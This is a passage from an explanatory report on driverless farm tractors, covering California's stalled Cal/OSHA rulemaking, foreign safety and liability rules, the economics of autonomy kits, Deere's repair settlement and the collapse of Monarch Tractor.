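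Several speakers distrusted the data. Mitch Steiger of CFT, a teachers' union that spoke in support of the farmworker groups, said the evidence so far was the industry's own assurance that everything was fine. He recalled a farm show in Tulare where several exhibitors couldn't demonstrate their machines because the machines weren't working. He wanted the tractor to have the best detection technology and a person aboard to take over when it failed. Jassy Grewal of the United Food and Commercial Workers, which has members in the fields around Salinas and in the Coachella Valley, asked the board to explain what had gone wrong with the data from Monarch's trial before anyone collected more. Renee Guerrero Deleon of the Southern California Coalition for Occupational Safety and Health wanted workers to be able to report accidents without fear of retaliation.

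Steiger's proposal would protect the crew, but it would keep the driver exposed to the chemicals. The growers have the better argument on orchard spraying, while the worker groups have the better argument on harvest work among pickers, at least until somebody measures how often the machines fail to detect a person. Board member Nola Kennedy suggested starting with tasks that don't need people beside the machine, such as spraying and tillage, whatever the machine weighs. This makes more sense than a weight limit because it lets useful machines run and still keeps heavy ones away from crews.

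Katten accepted that Cal/OSHA has no authority over a field where nobody is working, but said that employers should have to use signs, training and notice to make sure nobody wanders in.

### Three committee meetings and no new rule

The board had its staff set up an advisory committee that could discuss machines of any size. According to Agri-Pulse, the committee had 26 members from labor, farming, manufacturers, universities and state agencies.

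Their first meeting, held online on March 26, 2025, was mostly about data. Emily Bryson of the state's pesticide department warned that agencies couldn't process the amount of data needed, and that some of it would be out of date by the time they finished. Yancy Yap of Cal/OSHA asked how anyone would review a machine whose cameras and lidar came from different suppliers, even if each part had passed its own tests.

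The committee held its second meeting in Oakland over two days in May. A month later, Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Electronic Summary Version* (2025) described the committee's consensus so far as "bereft of substance". The third meeting, in August, probably included the field demonstration that members saw in Salinas that summer.

The committee found almost no figures on injuries from driverless tractors, in California or elsewhere. The board's staff then wrote up four options:

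1. Allow only light, low-powered, slow machines in fields with people.
2. Allow testing with a safety driver aboard or an observer nearby, in stages loosely based on the state's permits for driverless cars.
3. Require Cal/OSHA to approve each machine before sale, and require prompt reports of accidents and near misses.
4. Make no new rule and rely on variances.

Makers and growers disliked the first three options. Little pointed to Cal/OSHA's existing backlog, and the investor Connie Bowen said start-ups that raise money every 18 months would go out of business if they waited a year or more for a permit. Some preferred the fourth option, with better use of variances. Karen Carte of Agtonomy, a start-up that works with Kubota on orchard tractors, warned that the other three would add procedure and take time. Her company had applied for an experimental variance in January, but so far only Monarch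 had been through that process.

On November 20, 2025, the board discussed the report. According to AEM's *California Advocacy* (2025), the board "declined to vote" on the recommendation and told the committee to find something faster. This account overstates the victory, since the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Agenda* (2025) listed the subject as an update among other reports, and Alioto described the document as purely informational. AEM also estimated that the approach based on car permits could have taken close to a decade.

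In May 2026, Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Cal/OSHA Advisory Committees* still listed August 2025 as the committee's last meeting and gave no date for the next. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's agendas for June and September 2026 didn't mention driverless tractors. Its *2026 Meeting Schedule* shows no hearing on any proposed rule in October, although the board held two roundtables with stakeholders that month. The board met again on November 19 and will meet on December 17. At the end of November there was no sign of a proposed change to section 3441, and the board must give 45 days' notice before a hearing on one, so California is very unlikely to have a new rule until well into 2027.

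### Ways out of the data problem

Michael Miiller, who represents California's winegrape growers, said at the committee's first meeting that the state wants data before it changes the rule, but that the rule hinders collecting that data.

He was only partly right. Berg had already told the board that a tractor may drive itself among workers today if a driver sits at the controls and can take over. The rule prevents running it with an empty cab. The state first needs to know how often the machine fails to detect a person, and it can learn most of that with the driver still aboard.

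It needn't take long. Monarch's tractors detected workers thousands of times a month, so a trial on working farms could soon reach the 3,000 encounters suggested earlier for staged tests. Three things would make such a trial worth believing:

- Somebody other than the manufacturer has to count the misses.
- The encounters have to vary. The same six pickers passing the same tractor 500 times are closer to six encounters than to 3,000.
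- A careful driver will often brake before the tractor would have, so reviewers need recordings that show whether the software had detected the person by then.

A trial with a driver is less useful for learning how people behave around an empty cab. Mine operators learned that workers get into danger when they walk up to a stopped truck, and pickers might do the same with a stopped tractor. A second stage would therefore need an observer on foot with a stop button, and an experimental variance could allow that without changing the rule. This is close to the staff's second option, which seems the best of the four. Its weak point is funding, because Cal/OSHA is short of staff and a university would probably have to supply the observers.

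Data from other states would be cheaper. Shutske, the farm safety specialist, told the committee about a Carnegie Mellon study that tested path tracking and obstacle detection in a Florida orange grove, which is much more like California's farms than an Iowa cornfield is. Most of the other evidence is weaker. Harrison said that he and colleagues had asked farmers in several states whether any government observer had watched while they collected their data, and the answer was always no. Igino Cafiero of Deere suggested filling gaps with simulation. A simulation can safely repeat a child running out from behind a trailer a thousand times, but the results are useful only if the simulated child looks to the software as a real one would.

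Reports of accidents and near misses are worth requiring, but they will be incomplete. Harrison expected few reports from farms that rely on family members or immigrant workers. Protecting workers from retaliation would help with this. Workers also can't report that a tractor failed to detect them if they never noticed, so recordings from the machine would help too.

Cal/OSHA allows driverless machines in empty fields because it has no authority there, so it may also lack the legal power to require reports from the places where the machines already run. The legislature could grant that power, but the board probably can't.

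### Rules in Europe, Japan, Australia and Britain

The board's staff found no binding safety rules abroad written specifically for driverless farm machines. That is true but a little misleading, because the European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, sets binding rules for driverless machinery of all kinds. It applies from January 20, 2027.

Unlike California's rule, which concerns where the operator sits, the regulation sets out what a machine must be able to do without one. A driverless machine must either work inside an enclosed, protected zone or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles. A supervisor must get an alert when something dangerous happens and must be able to stop the machine remotely. The machine must be unable to operate when this supervisory function is off, which is stricter than letting a tractor finish its pass after the data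 link fails.

For most machines, the manufacturer checks its own design and declares that it complies, but an outside body must assess safety functions that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". It is less clear whether this requirement covers a network that engineers train at the factory and then leave unchanged in the field, which is how most obstacle detectors for tractors work. If it doesn't cover these networks, manufacturers could sell the software that controls whether a machine stops for a person without any outside assessment.

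Japan's agriculture ministry issued safety guidelines for robot tractors in 2017 and has since extended them to other machines. They divide the work of preventing accidents among the manufacturer, whoever introduces the machine, and the farmer. The first version called for somebody to watch the tractor from in or beside the field, ready to stop it. That saves less labor than Deere's system, but one person can drive a tractor while watching a driverless one next to it.

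Australia and Britain rely on voluntary codes. Australia's dates from 2021, and the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Documents, Comment Letters and Emails Shared with Committee Members* (2025) lists it among the reading for California's committee. The British Standards Institution published its code, BS 8646, in 2023. Under both codes, farms assess the risks of their own sites under ordinary work safety law. This lets farmers start using driverless machines at once, but an inspector may learn how well they assessed the risks only after an accident.

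None of these systems has a special liability rule for driverless farm machines, so general law decides who pays.

| Place | Rules for the machine | Who is liable if it injures a worker |
|---|---|---|
| California | Binding: a person at the controls when workers are near | The employer's insurance pays whoever was at fault, and the worker can also sue the manufacturer over a defect |
| European Union | Binding design rules from January 2027 | The manufacturer, for a defect in the machine or its software; employers under national law |
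| Japan | Ministry guidelines | Not settled by the guidelines; the manufacturer for a defect, the farmer for negligence |
| Australia | Voluntary industry code | Farm, manufacturer and supplier each have safety duties that they can't pass to one another |
| Britain | Voluntary code | The employer for unsafe work, the manufacturer for a defect |

The hard cases fall between these categories. For example, a tractor might hit a picker because mud covered half a lens. The farmer should have cleaned the lens, but the software should have detected the mud. In most of these places, a court would have to divide the blame, and the injured person would need an expert to explain the software.

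A new EU directive on product liability makes claims easier for injured people. It treats software as a product, and a court can presume a defect when the technology is too complex for the victim to prove one. It covers products sold after December 9, 2026, and the older law still applies to those sold earlier. Under both the directive and the EU's machinery regulation, a company that substantially changes a machine can take on the manufacturer's responsibilities. A dealer that fits a driverless kit to a ten-year-old tractor might therefore be liable as if it had built the tractor.

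## Working out whether a driverless tractor pays on a farm

Outside California, few laws stop farmers from running a driverless tractor on their own land, so the decision is mostly about money. The farmer buys a kit and usually pays a fee to use it. In return, nobody has to sit in the cab, the tractor can work longer days, and the farm may manage with smaller, cheaper machines.

### What the kits cost

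John Deere lists the kit's benefits for buyers but not its price. The closest public figure comes from Michael Porter, who told AgWeb that driverless tillage had paid off for some customers who spent $40,000 to $50,000 and covered 5,000 to 7,000 acres a year. He didn't make clear whether that was the price of the kit or the bill for one year. On 6,000 acres, $45,000 comes to $1.50 an acre if it is spread over five years, or $7.50 if it is a yearly bill.

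Deere also charges for use. In January 2024 it planned a low purchase price and a charge per acre or per unit, according to Farm Equipment's *Deere Talks Precision Tech Monetization at CES 2024*. Tyler Zima, the dealer's product manager, told Kramer that the fee started at about $4 an acre and that for 2026 Deere was trying a flat fee for unlimited acres, but he didn't say how much. Deere lists an unlimited license for See & Spray, its weed-spotting sprayer system, at $28,000. A flat fee doesn't rise with acreage, so it suits a farm that tills a lot but is a poor deal for a farmer who wants to try the kit on a few fields.

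Sabanto's prices are easier to find. Farmers Weekly's *£50k Sabanto Steward kit gets Fendt 700s working autonomously* prices the kit at $65,000 including installation, then $10,000 a year including guidance. Quint Pottinger's kit in Kentucky cost a similar $70,000. PTx Trimble, AGCO's precision farming brand, sells its driverless grain cart system for a one-time hardware price plus an annual service fee. The company doesn't disclose the price, which includes a Starlink connection. FAO's *ROBOTTI 150D* puts the price of a purpose-built field robot at about €180,000, far more than a kit.

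Farms may also have to pay for supervision. The Western Producer reports that Sabanto found many customers were too busy to answer the tractor's alerts promptly, so its own staff will now answer them for a subscription. Insurance is the hardest cost to estimate. Farmers Weekly notes that the farm owner is responsible for the machine and that there is no certificate showing it is safe to work with, so an insurer has little evidence for judging the risk.

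### One farm worked through

Suppose one tractor tills 5,000 acres a year. With a driver, it averages 12.5 acres an hour, a plausible rate for a farm that does a lot of slow, deep ripping, so the driver spends 400 hours a year in the cab.

Three of the other inputs come from Purdue Commercial AgCast's *When Will Autonomous Farm Equipment Actually Pay?* (2026), in which the Purdue University economists Chad Fiechter and Josh Strine discuss their study of driverless grain farming. They assumed a wage of $30 an hour, a driverless tractor that works at 80% of a human's pace, and six minutes of supervision for every hour it runs. In this calculation, the kit costs $45,000, lasts five years and has no resale value. The license fee is the $10,000 a year that Sabanto charges, because Deere's fee isn't public. The last line of costs is a guess.

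| Item | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Driver's wages saved (400 hours) | +12,000 |
| Supervision (6 minutes in each of 500 hours) | −1,500 |
| Kit | −9,000 |
| License | −10,000 |
| Interest, data connection, extra insurance | −2,000 |
| Result | −10,500 |

The farm loses $10,500 a year. It saves $2.10 of labor on each acre, after supervision, and has to cover $21,000 of costs that stay the same however much it tills. The break-even area is

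*yearly fixed cost ÷ (labor saved per acre − fee per acre)*

which gives 10,000 acres for one tractor. For comparison, the seven tractors Zima described averaged under 1,900 acres each in 2025, although three of them only started in the fall.

Under Deere's original fee, the farm would have paid $4 an acre to save $2.10, so it would have lost money however many acres it worked. At a wage of $30 an hour, that fee makes sense only with a tool that covers less than about 6.5 acres an hour, unless the farm gains something besides the saved wage.

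### Which numbers matter most

The next table changes one input at a time. The six minutes of supervision in the example come from two three-minute stops an hour, and the tractor's pace stays at 80% of a human's throughout.

| Change to the example | Break-even area for each tractor |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 acres |
| An hour of labor is worth $20 | 15,000 acres |
| An hour of labor is worth $60 | 5,000 acres |
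| The tool covers 25 acres an hour | 20,000 acres |
| The license is free | 5,200 acres |
| One stop every two hours | 9,000 acres |
| Six stops an hour | 14,000 acres |
| Two stops an hour, ten minutes each | 15,000 acres |
| One person must watch one tractor all the time | None |
| One person must watch three tractors all the time | 15,000 acres |

The break-even area depends most on the value of an hour of labor and the price of the license. Once the tractor is down to two stops an hour, reducing them further helps little. Even if it needed no supervision, the break-even area would only fall to 8,750 acres, because the supervisor's time is already a small part of the cost. Long stops matter more, and having to drive out to the field twice a day will add noticeably to a farmer's costs.

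The row on tool width reflects how little time a driver spends on each acre when the tool is wide, which leaves less labor for the kit to save. American grain farms have spent decades buying wider tools to cut that time, so a labor-saving machine is harder to sell to them.

If the law required someone to watch each driverless tractor, wages alone would make the switch unprofitable. The watcher would spend 500 hours at the field, compared with 400 for a driver, so the farm would pay $3,000 a year more for labor even before buying the kit. Letting one person watch three tractors would restore most of the saving.

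A speed limit makes a driverless tractor less profitable because the work takes longer. Cal/OSHA proposed a limit of 2 mph for small machines among workers. If a similar limit applied to a tillage tractor that normally runs at 5.5 mph, those 500 hours would become 1,375, or 76 days of 18 hours each. Few farms have that many dry days, so most would need a second or third tractor.

### Nights and short weather windows

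So far the example has given no value to finishing early, which is much of what the manufacturers are selling. AGCO added night work to its rival kit on December 1, 2026 (*PTx Trimble OutRun Autonomy Now Runs at Night*, 2026), and Deere's can already work at night.

A driverless tractor can work longer days, but the gain is smaller if it also works more slowly. A driver who works 12 hours at 12.5 acres an hour tills 150 acres. A driverless tractor that runs for 18 hours at 80% of that pace tills 180 acres, which is 20% more work in 50% more time. The farm would till more, 210 acres, if the driver worked the same 12 hours and the tractor then ran alone for six.

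Planting an acre on time can be worth much more than the labor spent on it. In the model of the 2024 solar storm described earlier, an Illinois farm lost about $32 for each acre of corn planted a week late. The farm in the example would cover its $10,500 loss if night tillage let it plant about 325 acres a week sooner. That could easily happen in a wet spring, but in a dry one the night work might gain nothing. Night tillage also helps only if planting is waiting on tillage.

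Industry claims about lateness are bigger and vaguer. Andrew Sunderman, who ran PTx Trimble, said that a third of Midwest acres are harvested late every year, costing farmers thousands of dollars (quoted in AgriTechTomorrow's *PTx Trimble Introduces Autonomous Retrofit Grain Cart For Mixed Fleets*, 2024). He was introducing a product meant to fix this problem, and the one-third figure depends heavily on what counts as late.

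### What the Purdue model found

Fiechter and Strine, with James Lowenberg-DeBoer, modeled the economics of a whole farm. They used a Purdue farm-planning program that searches for the most profitable way to use land, labor and machines, and set it up for a typical Indiana corn and soybean farm. They modeled the farm with a driver in every machine and again with no drivers. Strine then ran 72,000 combinations of wages, fees, kit prices, supervision time, pace and working hours.

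With today's performance, a kit price of $40,000 per tractor and a fee of $3 an acre for each pass, the driverless farm made $63 a hectare (about $25 an acre) less than the farm with human drivers. Wages would have to reach roughly $140 an hour before the driverless farm made more. Even with ideal machines, which match a human's pace and need hardly any oversight or fees, it made about $3 an acre less, and the break-even wage was $45 an hour.

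These results imply a labor saving that the podcast doesn't give. If raising the wage from $30 to $140 an hour makes up $25 an acre, the driverless farm saves roughly a quarter of an hour of labor per acre each year. At $30 an hour, that is worth about $7. Four passes at $3 each cost $12, so the fee alone is more than the saving.

The result slightly understates how well Deere's actual product would pay. In the model, a farmer must automate every task or none, while Deere sells autonomy for tillage. Strine said that using the kit for one task is worth studying next. Deere has also dropped the per-acre fee, at least for 2026. But the worked example above covers tillage alone with a flat fee, and the farmer still needs a very large area to break even.

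Driverless machines do pay when nobody can be hired at any wage, because the owner can't farm all the land alone and the machines bring in a crop that would otherwise not exist. Fiechter and Strine (2026), in *Are Autonomous Farm Machines Economically Ready Yet?*, also expect some early buyers to accept a lower return for a better life. In the 5,000-acre example, a farmer who would otherwise do all the tillage saves no wages and pays $60 for each hour out of the cab. Some farmers would probably accept that for a few October evenings with their families.

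### Why the British model is more favorable

Lowenberg-DeBoer, Franklin and colleagues (2021) used a similar model in *Economics of autonomous equipment for arable farms* and reached a much more hopeful conclusion. Their data came from the Hands Free Hectare, a project at Harper Adams University in England that has grown grain with driverless machines since 2017. They modeled farms of 66 to 500 hectares growing wheat, barley and oilseed rape. In the model, the driverless tractors worked 22 hours a day and needed supervision for 10% of that time, though the combine stopped at night because of dew.

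The two studies differ mainly in the size of the machines. The Purdue study put a kit on a big tractor, while the British one replaced the big tractor with several 38-horsepower ones.

| Set of machines | Price |
|---|---|
| 38 hp, driverless | £91,162 |
| 38 hp, with a driver | £67,900 |
| 150 hp, with a driver | £359,500 |
| 296 hp, with a driver | £723,500 |

Three sets of driverless machines could handle 450 hectares of crops (about 1,100 acres) for around £273,000. This let medium-sized farms get close to the lowest cost per tonne, which normally takes a large farm with large machines.

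Small driverless tractors saved the farm capital rather than labor. Small machines take up to five times as long to cover the same ground, so supervising them took about as much of the farmer's time as driving the largest tractor. Small tractors with drivers were also quite profitable in the model, but on 450 hectares they would have kept the farmer driving for 85% of a working year and required a lot of hired help. Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues doubted that a farm could find that help at the £9.75 an hour they had assumed.

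The comparison is weakest on the price of automation. In the table, automation adds only about £23,000 to a whole set of machines, including the combine, because the project adapted cheap drone software. Sabanto charges about £50,000 for one tractor. At that price, three sets would cost nearly £354,000, almost as much as one 150-horsepower set. The combine would still need a driver, and subscriptions would add £23,100 a year. This estimate is rough because the prices come from different years, but it removes much of the advantage.

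Sabanto makes the same argument for small machines. About 300 of its kits are in use in North America, mostly on tractors of under 150 horsepower working in groups of four or five. Sabanto's Mike Burdick told Farmers Weekly that a basic 150-horsepower tractor might cost 20% as much as a big tracked one. Four of them would then cost a fifth less than the big tractor, but kits for all four cost $260,000. The big tractor would have to cost over $1.3 million for the swap to save money up front. Burdick's argument about breakdowns is stronger. When a $20 sensor fails, a farm with five tractors loses only a fifth of its capacity for the day, instead of all of it.

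In an earlier study that Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues summarize, Shockley and Dillon (2019) calculated the most a Kentucky corn and soybean farmer could afford to pay for driverless controls, rather than guessing the price. In the study, driverless tractors did most of the fieldwork, while contractors handled harvest and some of the fertilizing. Small driverless machines had an advantage on farms of many sizes, especially small ones.

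Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues also expect small driverless machines to make small, awkward fields worth farming, which would give farmers less reason to rip out hedges. Al-Amin, Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues examined this in *Economic Implications of Field Size for Autonomous Arable Crop Equipment* by modeling fields of 1 to 100 hectares. Deere's large tractors are still far from handling small, awkward fields well. Zima told Kramer that they do best in a fairly square field, and he advises cutting off any corner that takes fewer than four passes and tilling it manually.

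### Who is actually missing

Manufacturers present driverless tractors as an answer to a labor shortage. According to AgWeb, Deere says more than half of the machine operator jobs that California farms advertise go unfilled. But those jobs may go unfilled only because the pay is too low. Fiechter, a former farmer, said he too had sometimes claimed he couldn't hire anyone, and that this perhaps reflected "how much I was willing to pay that person."

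In the Midwest, farms are mostly short of drivers only in certain weeks and at certain hours. Kramer said tillage drivers in Minnesota and the Dakotas are often retired farmers or teachers, who may agree to work only from nine to five. Zima thinks large farms have less trouble because they can employ people all year. A remote farm of 2,000 acres may struggle to find anyone, but it has few acres over which to spread the cost of the kit. On the figures above, each hour the kit freed there would have to be worth $150.

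A farm can gain from a freed hour of driving in two ways. If the tillage driver moves to a grain truck, nobody loses a job, and the hour may well be worth $60 or more, because a combine has to stop when its tank is full and there is no truck to empty it. If the farm doesn't hire a tillage driver that year, it saves $30 an hour and somebody loses ten weeks of seasonal work. AgWeb counted both the saved wages and the reassigned time in the payoff, but the same hour can't provide both, because a driver hauling grain still has to be paid.

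Sellers emphasize that drivers can be moved to other work. PTx Trimble concedes that its system can replace a tractor operator but says the goal is to free people for jobs such as feeding livestock or driving trucks. Deere's Jahmy Hindman was blunter, telling AgWeb that the main mission was to "reduce the dependency on unskilled labor." The Pottingers' case doesn't quite match either description. They had already cut employees during the drought, according to Morgan, so their tractor took over work the farm could no longer afford to pay anyone to do.

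Orchards have more jobs at stake. One person can watch eight of the GUSS sprayers that Californian growers use, so a grower who switches needs one worker instead of eight drivers. If Deere's vacancy figure reflects a real shortage of workers, many of those jobs were already unfilled, but if it mostly reflects low pay, the sprayers are replacing people who would have taken the work for a few dollars more.

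## What manufacturers gain from autonomy and who controls the machine

Most grain farmers would save little or nothing with a driverless kit, but Deere has its own reasons to keep developing one. Farmers buy large tractors when crops pay well and keep their old ones when they don't, so Deere's income rises and falls with theirs. Its large-farm division made an operating profit of $406 million in the quarter that ended on November 1, 2026. Deere's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) reported $604 million for the same quarter a year earlier, so profit fell by a third. Industry-wide sales of large farm machines in North America had already fallen by about 30% in 2025. Deere (2026) reported that the whole company still earned $4.86 billion in its 2026 financial year, helped by rising sales of construction equipment and smaller farm machines.

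Software fees are steadier than tractor sales because a farmer who puts off buying a tractor still has to till and spray, so a fee charged per acre or per year keeps coming in. Deere can also sell retrofit kits to farmers who are keeping their tractors.

### What Deere earns from software

In 2022 Deere set a goal of getting 10% of its revenue from recurring sources, such as subscriptions, by 2030. Its revenue in the 2025 financial year was $45.7 billion, so 10% would have been nearly $4.6 billion.

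Progress toward this goal is hard to judge because the figures Deere highlights measure use, not income. In August 2026 John Deere counted more than 520 million "engaged" acres, roughly those where a machine had recorded some work in the Operations Center, its online farm management system, within the past year. More than 190 million were "highly engaged", meaning farmers used the system for several jobs there. Nearly 1.2 million machines were connected.

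In 2022, Deere set targets for 2026 of 500 million engaged acres, half of them highly engaged, and 1.5 million connected machines. It has passed 500 million acres, but only about 37% of them are highly engaged, and it is about 300,000 machines short of its target for connected machines. An engaged acre may earn Deere nothing, because the basic service is free.

See & Spray, the weed-spotting sprayer system, is the best working example of a product that earns fees. A farmer buys a sprayer with the cameras fitted or adds them to an older one. Deere then charges $1 an acre on fallow land, where no crop is growing, and $5 an acre in a crop (John Deere, 2025). Under a guarantee introduced in 2025, customers pay the fee only if the system saves them money. An unlimited license, new for 2026, costs $28,000, equal to the fees on 5,600 acres at the higher rate.

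These fees are still far below the goal of $4.6 billion. Even if Deere had charged $5 on each of the 5 million acres that See & Spray covered in 2025, it would have collected about $25 million, or 0.05% of its revenue. It probably collected less, since some of the land was fallow and Deere bases the fee on the area left unsprayed. Deere also charges for satellite corrections and data connections, but it would need more than 180 products that each brought in $25 million to reach its goal.

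See & Spray is growing quickly, though. In August Deere said about a third of the North American sprayers on order would have it, nearly double the share a year earlier. It sells in a poor farm economy because it cuts one of farmers' biggest costs. By Deere's estimate, seed, fertilizer and crop chemicals make up roughly 70% of a farmer's operating costs. A tillage driver's wages are part of the other 30%, along with fuel and repairs, so a driverless kit can save less.

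A savings guarantee would also be harder to offer for driverless tillage than for spraying, where the machine can record how much of the field it left unsprayed. The savings from a driverless tractor depend on whether its owner would otherwise have hired a driver or done the job himself, which the tractor can't record.

Deere has said very little about how driverless tillage is selling. In November 2025 its chief executive, John May, told investors that the company had started taking orders for spring delivery, but he didn't say how many. The prepared remarks for the August 2026 call included adoption figures for sprayers, planters and bulldozer controls, but none for driverless tillage. Companies usually publicize strong sales figures, so sales are probably still small.

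### The fight over repairs

Repairing a modern tractor takes software as well as tools. Small computers control the engine, transmission and hydraulics, and a new electronic part may not work until somebody pairs it with the rest of the machine. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the government alleged in its complaint that Deere gave only authorized dealers the full version of its repair program, Service ADVISOR. Farmers and independent mechanics could get a reduced version that couldn't reprogram the computers or search Deere's troubleshooting database.

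In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, and a group of states that eventually numbered five sued Deere. They alleged that Deere had illegally monopolized these repairs, raising prices and leaving farmers waiting at planting and harvest. They also said internal documents showed that Deere saw the restrictions as a way to sell more parts. In *Attorney General Ellison scores win for farmers’ right to repair* (2026), Minnesota's attorney general called the practice illegal and said it had driven up farmers' costs.

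Deere argued that it couldn't monopolize repairs because its dealers, which are separate businesses, do the repairs. In June 2025 Judge Iain Johnston rejected this argument because Deere profits from the parts and decides who gets the software. His ruling let the case continue but didn't decide whether the allegations were true.

On July 8, 2026, Deere settled the lawsuit by the FTC and states over its repair restrictions before trial, without admitting or denying wrongdoing, according to Reuters' *Deere settles lawsuit by US FTC, states over equipment repair restrictions* (2026). For ten years, Deere must offer owners and independent mechanics repair tools equivalent to those its dealers have. It must also share any new repair tool once more than half of its US dealer locations have it. The price must be fair and reasonable, judged partly by what dealers pay and what owners can afford. FTC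 chairman Ferguson (2026) said farmers should have the same resources as dealers by the end of the year.

The settlement needs the judge's signature to have the force of law. The FTC still listed the case as pending in July, and it is unclear whether he has signed since. Deere agreed to comply in the meantime.

A separate lawsuit by farmers is also close to ending. In April, Deere agreed to pay $99 million into a fund for people who had bought repairs from it or its dealers since January 2018. The farmers' expert estimated the overcharges at $190 million to $387.3 million, according to DTN's *Deere Settles Repair Lawsuit for $99M* (2026), so the fund would cover about a quarter to a half of them. The class has more than 200,000 members, so the average payment would be less than $500 before legal costs.

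Jared Wilson of Missouri, one of the farmers who led the case, objects that the compensation is too low. The deadline for objections was December 4, 2026, and the judge will hold a hearing on January 19, 2027, according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026). Both sides have agreed that the settlement's repair terms mean the same as the FTC's.

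Deere had promised farmers repair tools before, but 404 Media reports that the tools were often missing, worse than the dealers' or too expensive, and that farmers' groups had little or no way to enforce the promises. A court order is much stronger than a promise, but farmers also have to know that the tools exist. *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Wired report that Deere's new repair service, PRO Service, had about a thousand daily users a year after its launch.

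### Does a driverless tractor justify a software lock?

Deere has defended its restrictions by saying they protect safety, emissions controls and security. After the settlement, it said it wanted to preserve its ability to support "equipment safety and innovation", as quoted in Equipment World's *Deere Settles With FTC, 5 States to End Right-to-Repair Lawsuit*.

The safety argument is stronger for a driverless tractor than for other tractors, but the emissions argument is not. A driver may notice that a repair has gone wrong and stop, but a driverless tractor has nobody in the cab to notice. Deere's current kit can correct for a slightly crooked camera, but a mechanic could still connect two cameras the wrong way round or leave a test setting switched on.

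This is a better reason to check repairs than to restrict them to dealers, whose technicians can also fit a camera badly. After any work on the cameras, the brakes or their computers, the software could block driverless operation until the tractor had detected a target at a known distance and stopped for it. The same test could apply to dealers, farmers and independent mechanics. The tractor could also record who did the work, which would help a court decide who was at fault after an accident.

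A lock can make a machine more dangerous. Tsai quotes a report that farmers had resorted to hacking their equipment's software to get it running again. A farmer who can't get a dealer to come out during planting might do the same to get past a camera fault. Hacked software on a driverless tractor is far riskier than a repair by an independent mechanic with the official tool.

How strong Deere's argument is depends on the kind of access:

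| Access | Danger to people near a driverless tractor | Reasonable safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Reading manuals and fault codes | Almost none | None |
| Restarting after an emissions shutdown | Little | A record of the restart |
| Replacing a camera or its processor | The tractor may fail to detect somebody | A detection and stopping test before driverless work |
| Resetting a security lock | An intruder could take control if it stays open | The lock closes again after the repair |
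| Changing how readily the tractor stops | Fewer false stops but more missed people | Only the manufacturer can change it, after testing |

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) gives owners the first four kinds of access. It covers any past, current or future Deere farm machine that depends on electronics, with no exception for driverless ones. Deere doesn't have to do anything that would break another law, but few American laws deal with driverless tractors, so this exception gives Deere few grounds to withhold tools. The order defines necessary repairs by factory specifications, so it doesn't appear to require Deere to let owners change how readily a tractor stops.

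The rule on new tools could leave a gap for driverless kits, which only some dealers are likely to service at first. If Deere gave a new camera calibration tool to just those dealers, it might not have to share the tool until more than half of its dealers had it. Farmers could argue that the order also covers any function reasonably necessary for a repair, and a judge might have to decide.

Even a farmer with every repair tool would still depend on Deere to run the tractor without a driver. The kit needs a license, and Deere's staff in California review the pictures when the tractor stops for an object. If Deere ended these services, the farmer could still drive the tractor from the cab, but the cameras the farmer had paid for would no longer let it work without a driver.

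Data can also make it harder for a farm to leave Deere. The Operations Center may hold years of field boundaries, guidance lines and harvest records, and although farmers can export much of this, moving it to another company's system takes work. After an accident, the most important data would be the camera images and the record of what the software had detected. The order's list of repair tools includes live and stored machine readings but doesn't mention the images. An injured worker might have to go to court to get them.

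### The rise and fall of Monarch Tractor

A farmer who depends on a manufacturer's software also depends on that manufacturer staying in business. Monarch, the Californian company that had petitioned the state for an exception to its driver rule, raised at least $220 million to build the MK-V, a small electric tractor it advertised mainly to vineyards.

Monarch looked solid. Its investors included CNH, and one of its founders, Carlo Mondavi, came from a famous winemaking family. According to Farm Equipment, these connections helped persuade dealers to commit money and staff. In July 2024 the company announced a $133 million funding round, the largest ever in farm robotics.

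One of the dealers was Burks Tractor in Idaho, which borrowed money to buy ten tractors for nearly $800,000, starting in early 2024. According to Precision Farming Dealer, Burks later sued, claiming that Monarch had described the tractors as "fully autonomous and not limited by location or time" when they couldn't run autonomously at all. Burks said that Monarch tried to fix them, eventually admitted their limits and then refused to take them back. Monarch denied the allegations.

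Monarch's announcements support part of Burks's account. In July 2024, months after Burks began buying, the company said its new funding would support "the development of Autodrive", its autonomous driving feature. In 2025 it launched a version for dairies that pushed feed along outdoor lanes, and said this was the first time a fully autonomous feature in a tractor of this kind had gone on sale. If both statements were accurate, Burks's first tractors can't have come with a finished version. But the statements don't show what Monarch had told the dealer.

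Patrick O'Connor, a customer and Californian winemaker who said he had tested the tractor for three years, told SFGATE that it hit his vines and was dangerous in self-driving mode. Farm Equipment quoted him as saying it was "never to a point where you could be driverless." He was only one user, and his complaint was partly about the hydraulics, but a tractor that can't follow a row of vines isn't ready to work among people.

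The company came apart within a year:

- In August 2025 Foxconn, which built the tractors, sold its Ohio factory and then stopped production.
- On November 19, Monarch warned 102 employees that layoffs were coming. It planned to stop making tractors and license its software to other manufacturers.
- In late 2025 dealers in several states sued. Many states require a manufacturer to buy back a dealer's unsold new machines when their relationship ends, and the dealers invoked these laws.
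- By January 2026 Monarch had entered an assignment for the benefit of creditors, according to a court filing described by iFixit. This is an alternative to bankruptcy in which an outsider sells the company's assets and divides the money among the people it owes.
- In April 2026 it left its headquarters and announced that "a large global equipment manufacturer" had acquired its core technology.

Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the deal, identified Monarch's buyer as Caterpillar in a story that Transport Topics carried as *Caterpillar Buys Autonomous Electric Tractor Firm Monarch*. Thorpe noted in *Caterpillar Absorbs Tech Stack from Struggling Autonomy Startup Monarch Tractor* that neither company had announced the purchase. But patent records show Monarch's intellectual property moving to Caterpillar, which makes the identification fairly secure.

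None of the dealers' suits is known to have reached a judgment. Even a dealer who wins may recover only part of the money, because Monarch's other creditors have claims on the same assets. A company that buys a failed firm's technology doesn't normally take on its debts or its promises to customers, so Caterpillar probably has no duty to update the tractors already on farms. Their owners may be left with obstacle detection that nobody maintains. The FTC's order wouldn't help them because it binds only Deere, and a right to obtain repair software is little use when the company that wrote it has gone.

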